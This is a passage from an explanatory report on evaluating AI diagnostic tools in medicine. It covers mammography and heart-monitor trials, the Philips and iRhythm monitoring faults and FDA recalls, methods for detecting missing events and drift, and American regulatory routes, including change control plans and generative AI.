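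Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

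ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers fell only from 93 to 82. Sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, because the extra cancers found at screening count in both the numerator and the denominator.

Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers. Results from later screening rounds and data on breast cancer deaths would provide better evidence.

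Clinics had to change little to use the AI. Kristina Lång, who led the study, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that starting mainly involves adding the software to existing computer systems. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, whereas doctors in the British practices had more to do when they used the stethoscope.

| Trial | Who got the AI | Detection with and without AI | Evidence about patients' health |
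|---|---|---|---|
| TRICORDER | Patients whom doctors chose, at most 1.8% | Ratio 0.94, not significant | No fall in diagnoses made in hospital |
| EAGLE | Everyone with a heart recording | 2.1% and 1.6% of patients | The trial was too limited in design to show it |
| Nigeria | Every woman in the AI group | 4.1% and 2.0% of women | More recorded deaths with AI, cause unclear |
| Sweden | Every woman in the AI group | 80.5% and 73.8% of cancers | Interval cancers 12% lower, not significant |

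The tools that raised detection reached everyone by default. The four trials differ in too many other ways to prove that this reach explains their results, but the stethoscope's contrasting results in Britain and Nigeria suggest that it does. The evidence does not establish any benefit beyond better detection. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor a later hospital trial of similar software could show whether patients stayed out of hospital or lived longer.

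### Whether every tool needs a trial

Trials take years, and the software they test can be updated in that time. The first woman joined the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. In the Swedish trial, a mammogram went to two radiologists only if it got the highest score, so an update could change who gets a second reader.

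The other objection to requiring randomised trials is the size they need. A trial of nearly 106,000 women was too small to settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. A small company with a tool for a rare disease could never run a trial that large, and requiring one might keep useful tools out of clinics.

A trial mostly tests a way of working, such as letting software decide which mammograms need two readers. So if a new version of the software does at least as well on the same stored images and flags a similar number of people, repeating the trial would probably add little. A new threshold, new users or a new role in the clinic would be a better reason to repeat it. The TRICORDER protocol allowed the researchers to supply newer hardware and software partway through the trial.

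Trials can also produce useful results before they end. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, the Swedish researchers found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen.

Routine records make large trials cheaper. Kelshiker and colleagues followed about 1.5 million people without contacting any of them or asking doctors to fill in study forms. But the data are cruder, because routine codes rarely distinguish the types of heart failure, and an untested patient looks the same in the records as a healthy one.

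Cheaper studies can also show which tools are ready for a trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored British mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The tool's threshold needed resetting because the live images differed from the stored ones. Without this finding, a trial could have spent years testing a badly adjusted tool.

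A health service that cannot install a tool everywhere at once can randomise the order in which sites get it, as the Houston stroke researchers did with most of their hospitals. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a German roll-out without random assignment. It covered 463,094 women, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives its detection rates as 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. That gain is more believable because it is close to the Swedish one, but on its own the German study could not rule out that the women or the radiologists in the two groups differed. Randomising the order in which screening centres started would have removed much of that doubt, and every centre could still have had the software by the end.

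## Failure reports and monitoring after release

A tool may stay in use for years after its trial ends, while the maker updates the software and clinics change how they work. Faults are then discovered mainly through complaints, reports to regulators and the maker's own checks. Two American heart-monitoring services had serious faults for years, and in both cases doctors did not hear in time about dangerous heart rhythms that the equipment had recorded.

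### Philips: events that no technician reviewed

Philips runs a home monitoring service for heart patients. A wearable device sends recordings to software that sorts events. Cardiology technicians then review the events and decide which to report to the patient's doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software ran with one of its analysis steps switched off, and some events never reached a technician.

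The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists the kinds of event involved, including episodes that the algorithm had identified as atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat, dangerously fast rhythms and failures of the heart's electrical conduction. Some of these events met the criteria for contacting the doctor. The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault.

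These reports do not prove that the fault caused the harm. People who wear heart monitors usually have symptoms or known heart disease, so some would have become ill even if a technician had seen every event. To judge a single case, an investigator would need to know when the missed event happened, what the doctor would have done, and whether there was time to do it.

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) lists the cause as "use error", although the FDA can change this category until the recall ends, and the recall was still open in April 2026. The fault was in the configuration of a single copy of the software that served about 41,000 customers, so any mistake was made by someone who set up that software, not by the doctors who prescribed the monitors. The recall covers versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the fault seems to have survived several updates.

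According to Philips (2025), the company's own surveillance found the problem and the service now works normally. Philips wrote to customers in December 2024, five months after the last affected recordings, and offered to analyse them again. It did not contact patients or use its normal urgent channels for dangerous events found in the second analysis. The correction therefore relied on staff at each practice to log in to a website, choose their patients and read the new reports, and any of these steps could also fail.

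An end-to-end test on the live system could have caught the fault. A tester would send a stored recording of each reportable rhythm and check that it reached a technician and then a doctor. Philips would have needed to repeat the test after every update or change of settings, because a test before release cannot detect a step that somebody switches off later. Testing the algorithm's accuracy would not have helped, since the algorithm had already identified at least some of the missed episodes.

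### iRhythm: a limit on transmissions

The Zio AT, the chest patch that sends recordings through a gateway to the ZEUS software, had a different fault. Its maker, iRhythm, had limited how many events each device could transmit. FDA's warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) gives the limits as 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected events. After reaching a limit, the patch kept recording, but the doctor learned of new events only from the final report, once the patient had finished wearing it.

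The FDA had cleared the device for long-term monitoring of patients outside critical care. But iRhythm marketed it for "near real-time monitoring" and for "high-risk patients", who are more likely to need treatment quickly. The limit of 500 automatic events, about 36 a day over 14 days, affected the patients with the most abnormal rhythms. A patient with two events an hour would reach it after ten days, and one with five an hour after four.

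In 2022, FDA inspectors at iRhythm found 28 complaints, dating back to June 2019, about episodes that were serious enough to warrant notifying a doctor but went unreported during wear because of the limit. One patient died after a series of dangerous rhythms. The doctor, who had asked to be notified of such events immediately, heard about them eight days later. Another patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of a fast rhythm, and the report came a week later.

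The device did not alert patients when it reached the limit for automatic events. According to the patient manual, the patch and gateway do not flash or make a noise when they are working normally. Patients therefore could not tell a working device from one that had stopped sending.

The inspectors also found that ZEUS held back recordings if the patient's registration was incomplete, so nobody could read the data that the patch on the patient's chest was sending. In some cases, iRhythm knew who the patient was but was waiting for billing or insurance details. According to the warning letter, the company had known about this since at least 2017.

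An endurance test could have revealed the danger of the limit. Engineers would have played two weeks of recordings from a patient with frequent abnormal rhythms and checked what happened to the 501st event. In a usability test for the registration fault, testers could have asked clinic staff to fit a patch to a patient with missing insurance details, and then simulated an emergency.

The inspectors also found that iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned gateways but validated the manufacturing process with new boards only. Because the tests did not match real use, they could not reveal that a reused board might still hold the previous patient's data. iRhythm used only new boards until it added a check for this.

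iRhythm argued that the transmission limit was a design limitation rather than a defect. It said it notified doctors when a patient approached the limit and offered a replacement patch. The FDA replied that doctors needed to know about the limit before they used the device. iRhythm also said it needed the registration details to meet Medicare billing requirements. In September 2022, it began a recall to tell doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete, but a patient with incomplete paperwork would still have no monitoring.

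Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023) reports that iRhythm promised to address the FDA's concerns and that the letter did not directly restrict production or sales. Philpott's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* (2024) reports that the FDA cleared design updates to the Zio AT in October 2024. In June 2026, the FDA's page for the warning letter still had no close-out notice, which the agency can add once it has confirmed a company's corrections. The clearance allows iRhythm to sell the updated device but does not show how often urgent notifications now arrive late.

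### Under-reporting and missing denominators

iRhythm already had some of the information it needed. Its systems created a ticket automatically when a gateway had been silent for four or 24 hours, and other tickets recorded patches that had lost contact with the skin. The inspectors found that the company did not class these tickets as complaints, so it did not assess whether it should report them to the FDA.

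After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints from about three and a half years and sent the FDA 13 reports. The FDA then identified two more cases that it thought the company should have reported. iRhythm had known about two deaths since October 2021 but reported them to the FDA 11 and 13 months later, instead of within the required 30 days. Companies can also disagree with regulators about what counts as reportable. Mark McCarty of BioWorld wrote in September 2024 that the FDA, after inspecting two iRhythm sites, thought the company should have reported skin irritation problems.

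Missed notifications are especially easy to under-report because a doctor who does not receive a message usually has no reason to expect one.

Even complete reports would lack a denominator, the number of people who used the device. These invented figures show how misleading a simple count can be:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 20 | 5 |
| Patients | 200,000 | 10,000 |
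| Reports per 10,000 patients | 1 | 5 |
| Share of incidents that anyone reports | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents per 10,000 patients | 2 | 50 |

Device A has four times as many reports as Device B, but Device B is 25 times as dangerous. Regulators normally know only the figures in the first row with any certainty.

The Philips recall record does give a quantity, about 130,000 "in commerce", but does not define the unit. Dividing the 109 reported injuries by 130,000 gives 0.08%, but this is not the risk of injury from the fault, because some injuries probably went unreported and some of the 109 may have had a different cause. The recall letter may also have prompted doctors to report injuries they would not otherwise have connected with the monitor.

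Incident reports are much better for learning how a failure happened than how often it happens. A single account of an eight-day delay showed that the transmission limit could keep a doctor from seeing a fatal rhythm, though nobody could calculate how often this occurred.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Researchers have also looked for patterns in recalls. The FDA counts corrections as recalls, including the one at Philips, where nobody had to return a device. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls.

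Of these recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that an earlier study found for all devices cleared by the same route. As a share of devices rather than recalls, about 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year. The researchers counted every pairing of a device with a recall number, so one fault could produce several of the 182 recalls.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring studies on new patients before clearance, or letting a clearance lapse if the maker does not supply confirmatory data.

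The odds ratio does not show that more validation would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so they would have counted a device as unvalidated if its maker had tested it but not published the results. They also left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, and devices cleared after 2022 had little time to be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. These companies may launch products too early, as the researchers suggest, but they may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them.

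*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found a weaker link. It examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024.

| Devices | Number | Share with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
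| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Before adjustment, the recall rate for devices without a clinical study was about three times the rate for devices with one. Adjusting for hardware and other characteristics made the difference much smaller. For a typical device with no safety reports, the model estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the 95% credible interval, the Bayesian equivalent of a confidence interval, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues still describe this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

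Hardware can break or overheat, which a study of the algorithm would not prevent. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it may explain part of their result if devices with hardware are also less likely to have published studies. However, Ren and colleagues also adjusted for the problems that users and makers had reported. If poor validation leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide some of the effect of poor validation, and the true link could be stronger than their study suggests.

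Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 had reports of software problems and 10 had reports of output problems. Ren and colleagues conclude that use problems most often triggered recalls. This is a stronger claim than their data support, because one device could have several kinds of problem and a report of a problem does not show that it led to the recall.

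The researchers also searched the FDA's incident database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a regulator that relied on these sources would have had no warning for about half of the devices.

### What clinicians should be able to see

A clinic does not have to wait for incident reports if it can see how the pipeline is working. The maker has data from all its customers, but the clinic knows which patients should be sending data and what happened to them. A reasonable division of the work might look like this:

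| Figure | Fault it could reveal | Who should see it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the last data from each patient | Lost connection or empty battery | Nurse responsible for the patient | The nurse, by contacting the patient |
| Share of unusable recordings | Badly fitted patches or poor lighting | Staff who make the recordings and their manager | The manager, by arranging training or repairs |
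| Events received and events reviewed | A routing fault like the one at Philips | Monitoring centre and the clinic's safety lead | The centre's manager, by finding the missing events and warning doctors |
| Delay percentiles | An overloaded server or too few technicians | Monitoring centre and IT staff | Whoever controls the server or the staff rota |
| Alerts per patient per day | A changed threshold or different patients | Clinical lead | The clinical lead, with the maker |
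| Share of alerts that staff override | Poor advice, or staff who no longer check it | Clinical lead | The clinical lead, by reviewing a sample of cases |
| Accuracy on a checked sample | Worsening performance | Clinical lead and the maker | The clinical lead, by deciding whether to suspend the tool |

Some of these figures need careful definition. "Last data received" could look normal after the patch has used up its transmissions, because the gateway may still be in contact with the server. A nurse would need to see whether the patch can still send an event, so for a device with a transmission limit, the screen could show how many transmissions are left.

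A low override rate may also mean either that the advice is good or that staff accept whatever the tool suggests. Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, made a similar point about X-rays in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). A clinician can satisfy a hospital's rule to look at every image with a brief glance, but the hospital will not know how often the clinician catches a serious error unless it checks.

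Schabacker also asked who has the authority to intervene. A hospital has to decide who can override one result, who can suspend the tool across a unit and who can declare it safe to use again. A nurse might be allowed to override a result, and the senior clinician on duty, including at night, might be allowed to suspend the tool. Restarting is less urgent, so the hospital can require a successful end-to-end test first. Staff also need to know how to care for patients while the tool is off, or they may hesitate to suspend it.

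### Checking for missing events

Suppose a monitoring centre expects 200 events a day and receives 150. If events arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The shortfall is then:

(200 − 150) ÷ √200 = 50 ÷ 14.1 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations

Chance alone would produce a count this low about once in 20 years, so somebody should investigate that day.

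Real counts vary more than this because one patient can have dozens of events in an afternoon, and clinics may fit fewer patches at weekends. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, the shortfall would be only 1.8 standard deviations, and a count this low would happen by chance about once a month. The centre should measure how much its own past counts normally vary and allow for the number of patients it is monitoring.

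A daily check can also miss a small, steady loss. If a fault removes 5% of events, the centre will receive about 190 a day instead of 200, a shortfall of only 0.7 standard deviations under the Poisson model. Over 30 days, it will receive about 5,700 instead of 6,000, which is 3.9 standard deviations below the expected count. A daily check and a monthly one would together cover sudden failures and small, steady losses.

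Neither check works if the fault was already there when the centre calculated its expected count. A more reliable method is to number every event on arrival and record either a technician's decision or the reason none was needed. If 200 events arrive and only 190 have an outcome, the centre can tell that ten are missing without a statistical model. This could have exposed the Philips fault within days, as long as the software counted events before the step that was switched off.

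iRhythm analysed the full recording after each patient returned the patch. Comparing that recording with the events sent during wear would have shown which urgent episodes the doctor had not heard about. This comparison comes too late for the patient who wore the patch, but it could protect later patients. Numbering events on arrival would not have found the fault, because the patch never sent the missing events.

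### Why drift is harder to see

Drift in the data or the model's performance may not show up in any count, although lost data can show up in one on the same day. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* lists possible causes of drift, including changes in the patient population, in how staff collect data and in a hospital's computer systems.

FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes research on detecting changes in a device's inputs, monitoring its outputs and finding out why its performance changed. Inputs are the easiest to monitor because the data are available immediately. A clinic can see that its patients are getting older or that a new camera produces darker images. Changes like these ruined the kidney model's predictions in its silent trial, but a model may also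 stay accurate despite them, so an unusual input is only a reason to check the model's accuracy.

Checking accuracy requires the true diagnosis, which may take months or years to arrive. It may never arrive for people the tool does not flag, because nobody sends them for a test. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people a month with a tool that has 95% specificity. The first column below shows a normal month, and the others show two changes that could follow.

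| | Normal month | The model gets worse | Fewer people are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| False alerts | 495 | 495 | 496 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 12% | 12% |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 30 | 8 |

The total number of alerts falls from 585 to about 565 in both cases, which is within the normal monthly variation of about 24. If the clinic follows up every alert, it will find a lower positive predictive value, but the drop is the same in both cases. So the clinic can't tell from the alerts whether the number of missed patients has tripled or gone down slightly.

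To find out, the clinic would have to test some people the tool did not flag. A random sample of 500 would contain an average of 0.5 missed cases in a normal month and 1.6 after the model got worse, so finding one case would fit either explanation. The clinic could learn more from the same number of tests by choosing more people who scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It would still miss a fault that gives ill people very low scores.

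A cheaper method is for the clinic to list patients with a confirmed diagnosis each month, however they were diagnosed, and check what share the tool had flagged. If the share drops from 90% to 70%, the model has probably got worse. This share usually overestimates sensitivity, because an alert makes a diagnosis more likely and some of the patients the tool missed are still undiagnosed. A drop in sensitivity may still be visible, but only once enough patients have been diagnosed.

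### Plans for national monitoring

A small hospital may have too few confirmed cases to detect drift for years, so pooling data from several hospitals would help. In 2025, the FDA asked for public comment by December 1 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and how to detect and respond to changes over time. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists human-AI interaction and the triggers for reassessing a device among the topics.

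Industry groups replied that the FDA should use existing controls, such as rules on complaints and faulty products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The two heart monitor cases partly support this argument. Philips says its own surveillance found its fault, and FDA inspectors found iRhythm's under existing rules. But the Philips fault had affected two years of recordings, and iRhythm did not follow its own procedures for handling complaints. Existing controls might be enough if companies also had to count what enters and leaves the pipeline, because they could then find a fault before anyone complained.

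The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources and infrastructure, according to 24x7. Resources matter because somebody has to collect the figures, check the sample and follow up the alerts. A rural clinic with one nurse may be unable to do this even with a good dashboard from the maker.

On December 3, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Schabacker had described the work two weeks earlier in Health Data Management, which reported that ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to measure performance over time. He did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

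ECRI has separately extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI tools. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. Voluntary reports to ECRI will have the same gaps as reports to the FDA, but the hospitals in the new project could also report how many patients they used each tool on, which is needed to calculate how often it fails. They could also compare results to help find the cause of a problem. If unusable recordings rise at one hospital, the cause is probably local, but a rise at every hospital on the day of an update would suggest a software problem.

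The results will depend heavily on which hospitals take part. Hospitals with enough staff to monitor their tools are the most likely to volunteer, and their failure rates may be lower than those of hospitals without the staff to do so.

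## Standards and legal requirements for these studies

The evidence a regulator expects for a connected diagnostic tool depends on whether the software is legally a medical device, what its maker says it is for, and how much harm a wrong result could do. Few of the rules specify a kind of study, so companies with similar tools can offer very different evidence.

### When software counts as a medical device

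In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. Congress has excluded some software from this definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the exclusions cover software for hospital administration, healthy living unrelated to any disease, patient records, and the storage, transfer or display of certain data.

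Some decision-support software is also excluded, but only if it gives its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The exclusion doesn't apply to software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart recordings, so the ZEUS heart software could not qualify. A program that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a diagnosis might qualify, but one that gives the same advice to patients would not.

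The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support emphasises that professionals should not rely primarily on the software's recommendation, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. But a doctor who can review a recommendation may still miss its mistakes. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors could read the full case.

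For software that is a device, the maker's statement of intended use matters more than the technology. The same chest patch could fall under quite different rules, as these illustrative claims show:

| Maker's claim | Probable US position | Evidence a reviewer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shows heart rate during exercise | Wellness product, outside device review | None before sale |
| Records abnormal rhythms for a doctor to review later | Moderate-risk device | Accuracy against expert-labelled recordings |
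| Alerts staff to dangerous rhythms as they happen | Moderate-risk device with more to prove | The same, plus alarm delays, lost connections and how staff respond |

A company may be tempted to seek clearance for the second claim but advertise the third. The FDA's complaint about iRhythm was partly about this kind of practice.

### The IMDRF's three-part evaluation

Regulators from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other countries coordinate their rules through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its documents have no legal force unless a country adopts them. In 2017, the IMDRF published guidance that divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. A cloud-linked heart monitor that detects atrial fibrillation might meet them like this:

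| Part | What the maker has to show | Evidence for the heart monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The output corresponds to the condition | Published research and guidelines, since doctors already diagnose atrial fibrillation from heart recordings |
| Analytical validation | The software processes its input correctly and reliably | Tests on labelled recordings, including noisy and interrupted ones, using the cloud software that patients will use |
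| Clinical validation | The output achieves the intended purpose in the intended patients and setting | A study of patients wearing the patch, with their usual clinic staff receiving the reports |

The first part is easy for atrial fibrillation but could be the hardest for a new kind of output. If the company claimed that a pattern in the recording predicted fainting within a week, it would have to show that link before its software's accuracy mattered much.

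The second part has a gap for connected tools because the guidance covers software, and the software's input starts when the data arrive. A company could test its cloud model on complete recordings, get excellent results and never discover that the patch stops transmitting after 500 events. The company can close the gap by treating the electrical signal at the patient's chest as the input and the report on the clinic's screen as the output.

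The tool's stated purpose determines how much the third part requires. In the British stethoscope trial, the device did not raise the rate of heart failure diagnoses. That result shows the device failed if its purpose is to increase diagnosis across a practice, but not if its purpose is to detect signs of heart failure in people a doctor examines. Under the IMDRF guidance, users should be able to achieve clinically meaningful results through reliable use, but measures such as sensitivity and specificity also count as evidence. A maker can therefore call a tool "clinically validated" after an accuracy study alone, and buyers should ask which study the maker means.

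In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, building on a set that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. Several address problems that have inflated accuracy scores. For example, developers should keep training and test data independent and choose a reference standard that suits the purpose. Developers should also assess the human and the AI as a team, in the setting where people will use the tool. A reader study could do this if it reported separately what happened when the AI's advice was wrong. The principles do not specify a study design or an acceptable error rate.

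### Three routes to the American market

The FDA puts devices into three classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company compares its device with one already legally on sale, called the predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 AI devices (96.7%) used this route.

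The FDA reviewer first checks whether the new device and its predicate have the same intended use. If so, the reviewer looks at whether differences in technology raise new kinds of safety question. If the differences raise none, the company has to show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench tests are sometimes enough, as they were for the Zio AT patch and the ZEUS software. The FDA can ask for clinical data if bench tests cannot show whether a difference matters.

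Companies have little general guidance on when a 510(k) submission will need clinical data. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed recommendations on the subject as "under construction".

Sensitivity can also fall over a series of these comparisons. Suppose reviewers let each new device have a sensitivity up to two percentage points below its predicate's because they consider that difference unimportant. If the first device has a sensitivity of 95% and each later device is compared with the one before it, the fifth could have 87% even though every company passed its comparison. Reviewers can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum sensitivity.

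The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA assesses the device on its own merits and writes "special controls", requirements that later devices of the same type must also meet. On November 30, 2026, the FDA published its classification of software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the classification first applied in December 2023 and that its special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

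Special controls can make a usability study compulsory. Those for retinal diagnostic software such as AEYE-DS require clinical performance data under expected conditions of use and a human factors test of how well the training program prepares users. Makers must therefore show that clinic staff can take usable photographs, which an accuracy study on stored images would not test. For other device types, the FDA's May 2026 guidance helps companies decide how much human factors information to submit.

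Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only three of the 691 AI devices went through this process.

Other American requirements apply whichever route a company uses. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, since February 2, 2026. By law, makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. This requirement covers many connected diagnostic tools, but a secure connection can still be too slow or fail to deliver an alert.

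The FDA has not yet finished its most relevant general guidance on AI. In January 2025, it published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life, which covers transparency, bias and what to include in a submission. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. In April, Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said it still planned to issue the guidance, according to MedTech Dive. *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT* described the guidance as a draft in October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that month that AI guidance was among the FDA's priorities for the new fiscal year. Even the final version will only make recommendations, and companies will be able to meet the law in other ways.

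### Plans for changing the model

A company that makes an important change to an authorised device normally needs another FDA review. This rule suits hardware better than AI models, which a company may want to retrain every few months. In 2022, Congress allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

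The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. A plan has three parts. For the heart monitor, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the atrial fibrillation model once a year on new recordings from the same patch |
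| Modification protocol | Test each version on 300 new patients with atrial fibrillation and 3,000 without it, and release it only if it meets fixed limits for sensitivity and false alerts |
| Impact assessment | Explain the risks of each change, such as more alerts for technicians to review, and how the company will control them |

If the new version detected 285 of the 300 cases, its sensitivity would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 92% to 97%. The company should decide before the test whether the measured sensitivity or the lower limit of its confidence interval has to meet the target, so that it can't later choose whichever rule lets the new version pass.

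The company also has to state in the plan which earlier version it will use for comparison. If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 90% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this. The company also needs new test patients from time to time, because reusing the same 300 would gradually inflate the score.

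An authorised plan does not let a company add a new intended use, replace the model without restriction or leave it to keep learning without supervision. If the plan covers only tests of the model, the company could still miss a change in how people work. For example, if a new version raised twice as many alerts, technicians might take much longer to review each one. The protocol for a connected tool should therefore include an end-to-end test and a limit on alerts per patient, as well as accuracy tests.

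### Generative AI in the United States

Generative AI is harder to assess because it can give different answers to the same question and users can ask it almost anything. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised roughly 1,450 AI devices, but the Congressional Research Service found no generative ones among them. A patient-facing application from RecovryAI had received "breakthrough" status in March, which speeds up work with the FDA but does not allow the company to sell the product.

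On August 18, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. According to the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026) summarises the paper's main ideas in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

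The paper proposes rating risk on two scales. The first is what the device does, ranging from giving information, to directing an action, to acting under supervision, to working autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. A chatbot that explains a heart report would be low on the first scale, while one that tells the patient to stop taking a medicine would be higher on both.

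The FDA would then assess a device's competence in two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Benchmark tests would measure its knowledge and safety behaviour. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, using past patients' data, a silent trial, actors playing patients, review by clinicians or a prospective study. In the Oxford-led chatbot study, people using the chatbots identified far fewer conditions than the chatbots did alone, which shows why the second stage matters. A silent trial or a test on past data would have missed most of this gap, because neither includes a user who has to decide what to type. Actors might miss it too if their script told them which symptoms to mention.

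Lenz writes that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that new names could add confusion. She also doubts a proposal to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA has offered this exchange before, but in her firm's experience has been reluctant to make it. There is good reason for caution with diagnostic tools, because patients a tool misses may not show up in any monitoring data for months.

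The consultation closed on October 19 with more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales for deciding how much evidence a company needs, but does not want them to become a new classification system. It asks for clear criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries in a grid would encourage companies to design around them. It also wants devices to be tested on specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, instead of being judged "competent" in general. This is sensible, because a high average score could hide a dangerous weakness in one task.

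The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is certainly less risky than one that adjusts medication today. But patients are usually less able than clinicians to recognise bad advice, so it would be reasonable to require a test with patients even for tools that appear low-risk.

Other groups disagree about who should do the work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want makers to be responsible for safety and performance because makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is probably right for the model itself, but a maker may not know that one clinic has poor lighting or that another has nobody to read alerts at night.

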